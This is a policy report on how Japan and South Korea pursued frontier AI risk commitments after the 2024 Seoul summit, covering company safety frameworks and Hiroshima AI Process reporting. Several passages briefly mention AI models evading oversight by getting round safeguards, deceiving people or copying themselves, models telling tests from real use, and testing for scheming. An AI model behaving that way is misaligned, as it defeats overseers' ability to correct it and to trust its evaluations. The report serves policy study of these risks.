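# Japan and South Korea on frontier AI risk since the 2024 Seoul summit

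## What the Seoul summit of May 2024 asked of governments and companies

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed a first summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Governments issued three texts in Seoul, all of which Japan and South Korea signed, and a group of companies issued a fourth. By signing, the two countries backed the aim of finding and limiting severe harms from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control (the "frontier-risk agenda").

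Both countries have since passed AI laws, and both run a public institute that tests AI. This doesn't show how seriously they took the agenda, since a law can leave the most capable models unregulated and an institute can spend its time on other work.

### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, the network processes large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The data, staff and computers for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars,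 so few companies build one.

"Frontier" is a relative term. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there in 2026, and a promise or rule that covers only frontier models may not apply to a company whose models trail the leaders.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 steps a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would need a little under four months.

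Lawmakers can turn such a total into a compute threshold, so that a rule applies only to models above it. This is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before anyone has tested what the model can do. But the figure is only a rough measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when they answer. A count of training steps leaves out the computing used to answer.

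The evidence of harm is firmer for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is still hard to tell how far the need for materials and equipment would stop them. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI for cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

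Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. That judgement predates the more capable models of 2026.

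Governments therefore face what the same researchers call an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may make rules that are useless or harmful, but if it waits for proof it may leave people exposed. The dilemma also makes Japan and South Korea harder to judge, because a government that held back in 2024 may have doubted the danger or been waiting to learn more about it.

### What began at Bletchley

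At the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, Japan and South Korea, and the European Union (EU) agreed on a description of the problem. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that frontier models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintended. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds that frontier AI might amplify risks such as disinformation.

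The countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies for dealing with them. Their approaches could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they were to consider the importance of proportionate regulation that favoured innovation. A government could therefore choose guidelines over legislation and still fairly claim to be acting within the declaration.

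A smaller group, which included Japan, South Korea and several leading AI companies but not China, met on the second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They also planned to invest in public bodies able to do such testing, "depending on their circumstances". At the same meeting, the United Kingdom launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them. A government without such an institute has to rely largely on what developers tell it about their own products.

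### The four Seoul texts

The Australian Government published the three government texts together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). AGORA archived the full text of the companies' promises as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Text | Signatories | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity | None |
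| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May | The leaders who signed the Declaration | Build a network to advance the science of AI safety | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Identify the point at which frontier risks become severe | Proposals before the next summit, in France |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework and keep risks within its limits | The summit in France |

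All four are soft law rather than hard law, which imposes legal duties backed by orders or penalties. A signatory that ignored them would face embarrassment but no legal consequence.

The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and called for more international cooperation. They also promised to keep supporting the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort that Japan had led in 2023 among the Group of Seven (G7) advanced economies. Japan could therefore present its work on the Hiroshima process as part of the Seoul agenda.

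The leaders were vague about the dangers of AI, citing a "broad range of risks" without mentioning weapons or loss of control. They referred to frontier AI in only one sentence, about the particular responsibility of the organisations that develop and deploy it.

The Statement of Intent, an annex to the Declaration, deals with the science of testing. In it, the leaders expressed an ambition to form an international network and listed steps that it "may include": sharing information about models' abilities and risks, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests. No leader promised a budget, staff numbers or a date, but this part of the summit led most directly to an organisation. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records the network's launch in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the Japanese and South Korean institutes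 among its ten founding members.

The Ministerial Statement, issued on the second day, contained the governments' most specific language on severe risk. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Their examples did not include large cyberattacks, which had been a special concern at Bletchley.

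The ministers accepted a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own countries, and an increasing role in promoting credible outside testing of models that were developed there and could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, meaning the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, but did not promise to adopt them. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release of 22 May, presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

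The clause on testing is also limited to models developed within a signatory's own territory, which matters for middle-sized AI powers. A government whose companies built no frontier models could comply fully without doing anything, even if millions of its citizens used dangerous models from abroad. The clause on frameworks is wider because it also covers the deployment and use of frontier models.

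China took part in the ministers' meeting but is not listed as a signatory, although it had joined the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies, were the most detailed of the four texts. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two South Korean firms, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics. No Japanese company signed. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, none of them Japanese, joined in February 2025.

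Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. Under this framework, the company assesses a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft. It also decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. For example, if a company sets a threshold at meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, and tests show that a new model gives such help, the company has to add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If no safeguard brings the risk back below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

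That last promise is strong, but the text gives companies several ways to soften it. Each company sets its own risk threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. It need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models. The commitments cover only frontier models, so a company could argue that its models were not advanced enough to count.

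Governments did gain from the arrangement, because companies were to take advice on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share with those parties some of the information they could not publish. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Two signatories had their headquarters in South Korea and none in Japan, so of the two governments only South Korea's had signatories of its own to consult and press.

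Some supporters saw the commitments as a first step. In the UK government's press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the AI company xAI, said the promises helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico had reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access. When asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, the British technology ministry replied that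 the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Innovation and inclusivity beside safety

Bletchley had been a summit on AI safety. The Seoul organisers dropped "safety" from the title but kept it as one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Inclusivity meant that people and countries should share in the benefits of AI. Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean deputy national security adviser, told reporters that the agenda would add innovation and inclusivity "on top of safety" and cover AI's positive aspects, according to Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*.

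The hosts, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of Britain, varied their emphasis in a joint article published on the eve of the summit. Their principles were innovation, safety and inclusiveness, in that order, as The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit* reported, but the article's title, which The Japan Times (2024) gives as "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom", suggests a call for stricter rules.

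When Yoon opened the leaders' session the next day, the only risks he named were a widening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), he called for safety to protect society's well-being and democracy, and announced that South Korea planned a safety institute. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, could not attend live and sent a recording, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio* (2024), in which the only risk he specified was disinformation. He spent most of it on the Hiroshima AI Process, which he called complementary to the Seoul initiatives, and on Japan's new business guidelines and safety institute.

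Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Shoji Nishida, to the ministers' session on 22 May. He too spoke about the Hiroshima process and the institute, which he said would work with partners towards an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk, according to his ministry's summary, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024).

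Neither leader mentioned catastrophic harm in their opening remarks, though both had a natural occasion to do so. The ministerial text that their governments adopted a day later was explicit about chemical and biological weapons and about AI that escapes oversight. The remarks are weak evidence of either government's priorities, because such remarks are short and ceremonial, and a leader who speaks of deepfakes to a general audience may have officials working on pathogens. Disinformation was also a minor part of the Bletchley text. The strongest language came from a collective draft, and it is hard to know how much of it either government would have written alone.

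*The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found "some merit" in the criticism that Seoul's wider agenda had diluted what made the Bletchley summit distinctive. It still judged Seoul a success, mainly because of the growing number of safety institutes and the agreement to link them. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the next summit.

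The texts partly support the dilution argument. The Declaration gives safety no priority over innovation and inclusivity. In the Ministerial Statement, safety has the longest section, with six paragraphs against four for innovation and three for inclusivity, and the only future policy work with a target date concerns severe risks. The innovation paragraphs are broader and include support for small firms, AI in public services and low-power AI chips, which South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also raised in his closing comments. Safety was therefore still the most developed part of the agenda in May 2024, but governments had also adopted two other goals and could later shift their attention to those without going back on anything they had signed.

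### Three readings and four tests

What Japan and South Korea each did after the summit can be read in three ways. The government may have meant what it signed in 2024, then abandoned the commitment or let it shrink as other aims came to matter more. It may never have been strongly committed and signed because hosts and allies usually do, in which case its later inaction was not a change of policy. Or it may have kept to the agenda through other means, such as domestic law, company reporting or cybersecurity policy, while the language of the summits fell out of use.

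These readings imply different patterns. If a country retreated, its efforts must have peaked and then declined. If its commitment was weak, its efforts should look much the same throughout. If its work continued in another form, that work must still address severe harms from frontier AI, whatever it is called. A programme on deepfakes or hiring bias may be worthwhile, but it would not count. The answer may differ between the two countries and from year to year.

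Four tests help to tell the readings apart.

- **Binding duties.** Does the law oblige developers of frontier models to do something about severe risks, and can an authority order or fine those who refuse? A duty on paper can still be hollow, if the threshold sits above every existing model or if nobody enforces it.
- **Staff and money.** How many people work on severe risks, with what budget, and what do they test? Cuts would point to retreat, and a small budget from the beginning would point to a commitment that was never strong. An institute's total headcount can mislead here, because much of its work may concern ordinary product quality.
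- **Costs accepted.** Has the government given up anything for the agenda, by overruling its own industry, say, or by displeasing a powerful ally? This is the most telling of the tests, since a government has little reason to pay for a policy it does not believe in. It is also the hardest to observe, and a country with few frontier developers may never face the choice.
- **Signatures on later texts.** Did the government sign what came after Seoul, and did those texts still deal with severe risks? A signature costs little, so it proves little. A refusal to sign tells more.

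In May 2024 the two governments did well only at signing statements. South Korea's draft AI law had failed to pass before the summit (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024*, 2024), and its safety institute was still a plan. Japan had a three-month-old institute and guidelines for business. Neither government had yet made any visible sacrifice for the agenda. Because they had little in place to abandon, a real retreat would have to involve dropping plans before they took effect or weakening measures adopted after Seoul.

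## What became of the Seoul promises in South Korea and Japan

Two of the Seoul promises were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks, and ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds of severe risk. Most of the companies published something. The governments had no shared thresholds by the summit, and later rules in Europe and California left each developer to set its own.

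### Who signed and who published

By December 2025 the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had 20 signatories. In its tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework, including Naver, and six without one. METR puts IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

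Whether Samsung kept its promise therefore depends on what counts as a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of 20 companies broke the promise, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung are among the eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only the other six. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in February 2025 and found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the Commitments. It gave no company a grade above B-minus.

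None of the 20 signatories is Japanese, although the list stayed open after the summit. No Japanese company signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge either, a separate and much broader promise about responsible AI, innovation and social benefit.

"The World and Japan" Database (2024) lists Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom as the pledge's South Korean signatories. Japanese companies had made no Seoul promises to break. Japan's own channel for company disclosure was the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework.

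### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver, which develops the HyperCLOVA X language models, published its framework almost eight months before the deadline. Its founder, Lee Hae-jin, said in May 2024 that the company would release a framework the next month, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) came out on 17 June.

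Naver named two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which is starker than anything the governments signed in Seoul. It defined misuse as using AI to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise against its intended purpose. Some much larger developers covered less. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of loss of control in Meta's framework, for example.

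Naver aimed to test frontier systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. It suggested using training compute as a rough guide to performance. Naver did not say what test result would be alarming or how it would respond to one.

Naver's rules on misuse were more definite. The company assessed whether a system served a general or special purpose and how much it needed safeguards.

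- If a general-purpose system had little need of safeguards, Naver would release it and monitor it.
- If a general-purpose system had a high need, Naver would withhold it until it had added more safeguards.
- If a special-purpose system had a low need, only authorised users would get access.
- If a special-purpose system had a high need, Naver would not deploy it at all.

For example, Naver would not release a public chatbot that gave useful advice on making a toxin until it had blocked that advice. Naver said the outright ban might arise "in theory".

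Naver's Future AI Center brought teams together to discuss risks, a working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk committee made the final decision. Naver worked with universities on research and in April 2024 had invited the public to try to provoke harmful answers from language models, but it gave outsiders no part in deciding whether a system was safe to release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. Naver's is among the nine with conditions for halting deployment and the nine with a testing schedule. It is one of three without capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without new safeguards. It also has no conditions for halting development, although the Commitments covered development as well as deployment. It is the only framework with no measures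 to protect model weights from theft.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver got 10%, the second-lowest score. The median was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Naver earned 90% for both test frequency and board-level oversight, but nothing for securing its models or sharing test results with outsiders. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. The researchers scored what companies had written, so Naver may have done more or less in practice than its score suggests.

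### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver replaced this text on 7 July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) does not mention loss of control or biochemical weapons. It also omits the three-month testing schedule and the explicit rule against deployment.

Naver now classifies risks by who might be harmed (users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem") and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or protection from unjust discrimination). It applies its strictest rules to services that count as high-impact AI under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a category for sensitive uses such as health, hiring and lending. If such a service could have a large effect, Naver assesses it before launch and keeps testing it afterwards.

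The company said it made the change because it was adding AI across its services, those services increasingly combined several models, and the AI Basic Act had come into force. Song Dae-seop, who leads its AI safety policy, told a forum in Seoul that the task had grown from making one model safe to running services for tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

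This argument has some merit. A company that builds a shopping assistant on another developer's model can't control how that model is trained, and checking the finished service may be the most useful thing it can do. But Naver still develops its own models. If one of them could help someone make a pathogen, that ability would matter in any service that used the model, and a review centred on shopping or search could easily miss it.

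Naver publicly explained its shift towards services, as the Commitments required, but did not explain why it had dropped loss of control. Its oversight became more developed, with a dedicated AI Safety Center from March 2026 and a promise to seek advice from independent experts. But the new framework is weaker than the old one on severe risks.

### Samsung's narrower document

Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI in consumer devices. It describes tests for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a "red team" that attacks Samsung's models to find weaknesses. If the tests reveal a problem, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. These are sensible product checks, but Samsung sets no threshold for severe risk and no point at which it would stop development or deployment.

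Samsung also describes its Seoul promises differently from the official list of signatories. On its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge and fulfilled it by announcing its safety framework around the time of the Paris summit. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed. Samsung could argue that small models running on phones and appliances fall outside those commitments. That would explain the lack of thresholds, but it would also mean that signing had committed Samsung to very little.

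| What the Commitments asked for | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on severe risks | Loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons | Harm to life is one category among several | Mainly product safety and security |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | No capability thresholds | None | None |
| A point at which deployment stops | Yes, for misuse | No explicit rule | None |
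| A point at which development stops | None | None | None |
| Testing before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Every three months or at sixfold performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval | Periodic, with no fixed interval |
| Clear responsibility inside the company | Board decides | Board decides | Strategy team manages the process |

### The shared thresholds that ministers had promised to work on

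The companies are responsible for the gaps in these documents, but governments also left a gap by not setting shared thresholds of the kind that ministers discussed in Seoul. The Commitments, in the copy archived by AGORA, call for companies to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. Shared thresholds could have served as such an agreement. Without them, there was no common threshold for Naver and Samsung to adopt or for outsiders to judge them by.

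Companies that did set thresholds defined them differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Because Amazon's baseline can rise as other public tools improve, while OpenAI's is fixed, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Amazon's.

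METR quotes two later sets of rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. Under the EU code, developers define their own tiers of risk. The California law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use. Both make companies disclose more, but neither quoted passage sets a common level of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discusses thresholds for biological risks. The Forum, an industry body, can help its members compare methods, but it can't commit governments to a limit.

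Japan and South Korea share responsibility with the other signatories for the lack of common risk thresholds. The UK government's announcement named no country to lead the work. It is unclear from the outcome alone whether Seoul or Tokyo pressed for common thresholds and failed, or let the idea drop. South Korea had the better opportunity to lead because it co-hosted the summit. It later wrote a training compute threshold into its own rules, but this only helps determine which developers have duties and does not define what level of risk makes a model unacceptable.

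### South Korea's follow-up as host

The hosts built little follow-up into the Commitments. Companies had no duty to report to the British or South Korean government after publishing their frameworks, and the text set no date for a review after Paris. The British government's page for the Commitments records one update, on 7 February 2025, when officials added new signatories. Nonprofits such as METR, SaferAI and The Midas Project publicly checked which companies had kept the promise.

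Meetings on AI safety continued in Seoul, where experts gathered on 15 May 2026 to discuss the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and its policy implications. The British Embassy hosted the event, and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded research body, organised it with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). The meeting is evidence that South Korean researchers were still interested in severe risks, but only weak evidence that their government was following up its own summit.

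The South Korean government had its best chance of influencing Naver and Samsung, because both are based in South Korea. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver's 2024 framework no credit for consulting regulators or the public on how much risk to accept, but ten of the other eleven companies also received none. By 2026 Naver was reporting cooperation with South Korea's AI Safety Institute, but it had also removed from its framework the severe risks on which government advice would have mattered most.

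The government also supported AI developers outside the Commitments. In January 2026 it cut the group led by Naver's cloud business from its national AI foundation model project, a contest to develop large models domestically, The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the next round. LG AI Research and SK Telecom had signed the broader Business Pledge, but none of the three was on METR's list of companies that had promised to publish a framework for severe risks.

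## The Hiroshima AI Process and its company reports, 2023 to 2026

Japanese companies made no promises in Seoul, but several have used the Hiroshima AI Process to describe how they manage AI risk. Japan and the other G7 countries launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, during Japan's G7 presidency and six months before the Bletchley summit. The process is therefore the first place to look for signs that Japan pursued the frontier-risk agenda in another form.

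### The principles, the code and the Friends Group

G7 ministers adopted the two main texts in December 2023 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The International Guiding Principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The International Code of Conduct gives developers more detailed guidance in 11 actions, which include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and contributing to technical standards.

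The first action deals with testing, and the risks it lists include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Japan had therefore helped write severe risks into an international text before it signed anything in Seoul, although neither Hiroshima text is legally binding.

Japan then sought support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, less than three weeks before the Seoul summit, Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at a meeting in Paris. It began with 49 countries and regions, according to *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and one region, along with 26 partner organisations, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported. Members support the "spirit" of the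 process, hold seminars on AI governance and study how different countries' rules fit together. They do not have to test models or regulate anyone, so the group's growth is weak evidence that they are committed to controlling frontier AI, though it is good evidence of Japan's diplomatic effort.

South Korea is not in the G7 and did not help write the principles or the code. It appears to belong to the Friends Group, and it endorsed the code more explicitly in the Seoul Declaration. Neither step obliged South Korean companies to do anything.

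### How a company reports

At first there was no way to tell which companies followed the code. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 promised to develop a way to monitor it and gave the work to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that includes Japan and South Korea. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

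1. An organisation checks that it is eligible. It must develop or deploy advanced AI and have its base in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another place that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. "Advanced" has a very broad meaning here, with no compute threshold.
2. It completes an online questionnaire in seven sections and attests that its answers are accurate. For the open-question format, the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives an estimate of three to four hours.
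3. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true.
4. The OECD publishes the report in full under the organisation's name.
5. The organisation reports again within 12 months. The OECD may also request further information in between.

A company that never reports faces no consequences. In its launch announcement for the current version, the OECD (2026) said organisations are "invited" to update their reports yearly. The OECD may remove a company from the "HAIP Brand", its public list of participants, if the company goes more than a year without an update, gives false information or acts against its own report. OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so someone else would first have to discover that information was false.

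In the first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, companies answered mostly in their own words. They described how they classified risks, "such as unreasonable risks", and how they tested whether a model was fit to leave development. They explained how they protected unreleased model weights and whether they had a programme to detect insider threats. They also said whether they learned from other organisations' incident reports and how they shared their own. The questions on severe risk were so general that a company could answer them all without mentioning weapons or loss of control.

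The OECD replaced this form on 28 May 2026 with the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which combines tick-boxes with written answers and deals with severe risk more directly. A company can tick a box to report that it has capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or dangerous autonomy. It must then explain how it defines the point at which a severe risk would be unreasonable without adequate safeguards. A footnote to this question cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

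Other new questions cover who approves a model's release and on what evidence, and whether a national AI safety institute took part in testing. Companies also describe how an incident leads to corrective action, and they can list security precautions such as isolating a model from the internet during tests.

The OECD has made thresholds, which the Seoul work left unfinished, a permanent part of an international reporting form, but it has not set any itself. Companies that have thresholds choose their own, and those without any may describe their policies or decision process instead.

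### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and 25 organisations had reported by the end of that year. Another 35 reports followed in the first 11 months of 2026.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
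| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Japan supplied more reports than any other country in the first year, from ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Six of the nine reported again in 2026, and Cognisant and Ubie reported for the first time. The other three, ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, had not renewed their reports by the end of November, although they had pledged in May to use the new form.

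Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 when it came out. Six months later, fewer than half of those on the OECD's list had published a report. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD set no binding deadline, so they may still report, but it encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September if they wanted to be part of its next review.

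Almost no South Korean organizations have taken part. Fayston Preparatory School reported in both years, and By My Side Labs joined it in November 2026. Naver and Samsung, the two South Korean signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, have never reported, nor have LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT or Kakao. The Hiroshima reports therefore contain no information on how South Korea's main developers handle severe risk.

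OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, while Meta and xAI have not reported. Most of the growth in 2026 came from smaller companies and from firms that use AI rather than train frontier models, so the additional reports add little information about frontier AI. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it said it wanted to reach beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized enterprises.

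### What OpenAI and NTT disclosed

Two reports from April 2025, both written for the first questionnaire, show how much depends on the company that fills it in.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers severe risk in its first answer. OpenAI grades its models by capability. It must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level, or before further developing one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks and for the ability to act autonomously. The report names outside testers, including the American and British safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

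OpenAI's answers show which dangers it looks for, who helps, and at what stage it has promised to hold a model back. The answers on severe risk do not include test scores or show how close any model came to a threshold. For some of this information, OpenAI refers readers to the system cards it publishes with new models.

NTT's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the Japanese telecommunications group sorts its AI projects into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high and limited. NTT bases these levels on the EU's AI Act and Japan's guidelines for business, and staff assess each project with a standard checklist. The company seeks outside testers for language models intended for public use, while its own teams check systems built for a single organisation. The problems discussed in detail are false answers, bias, privacy, copyright and attacks on NTT's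 systems. The report does not mention biological or chemical weapons or loss of control, and it gives no capability threshold.

Much of this difference comes from the kind of work the two companies do. Many of the systems in NTT's report answer questions by searching a customer's documents, so a checklist on privacy and false answers suits them well. NTT also reported research on "extremely lightweight" language models, which are far from the frontier. The omission of pathogens is not necessarily negligent, but it shows that a large Japanese company can take a full part in the Hiroshima process without saying anything about the harms at the centre of the Seoul agenda.

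A frontier developer can also take part without putting much in its report. Almost every answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to a section of the company's website. The information may well be there, but Anthropic can change those pages at any time, so a reader a year later can't easily tell what the company said when it reported.

### Studies of the reports

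For the main independent study, Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people working on AI, and interviewed some of the people who had designed or used the framework. They saw value in the framework, partly because writing a report made companies sort out who was responsible for what. But they found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave results, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do.

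The reports were also hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in focus: thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which prompted companies to confirm that they had a policy without explaining what it did.

They found that telecommunications and IT services firms tended to handle AI through their existing committees and security procedures, and engaged little with frontier risks. This matters especially for Japan because several of the Japanese reporters, including NTT, KDDI and Fujitsu, are companies of this kind.

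The OECD reached a more favourable view in its own study of the first 20 reports. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of that study, notes that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but concedes that the reports were sometimes hard to compare. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it could punish honest companies and discourage others from reporting. This fear is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that leaves it out. But without some way to compare reports, companies gain little from being more careful than others.

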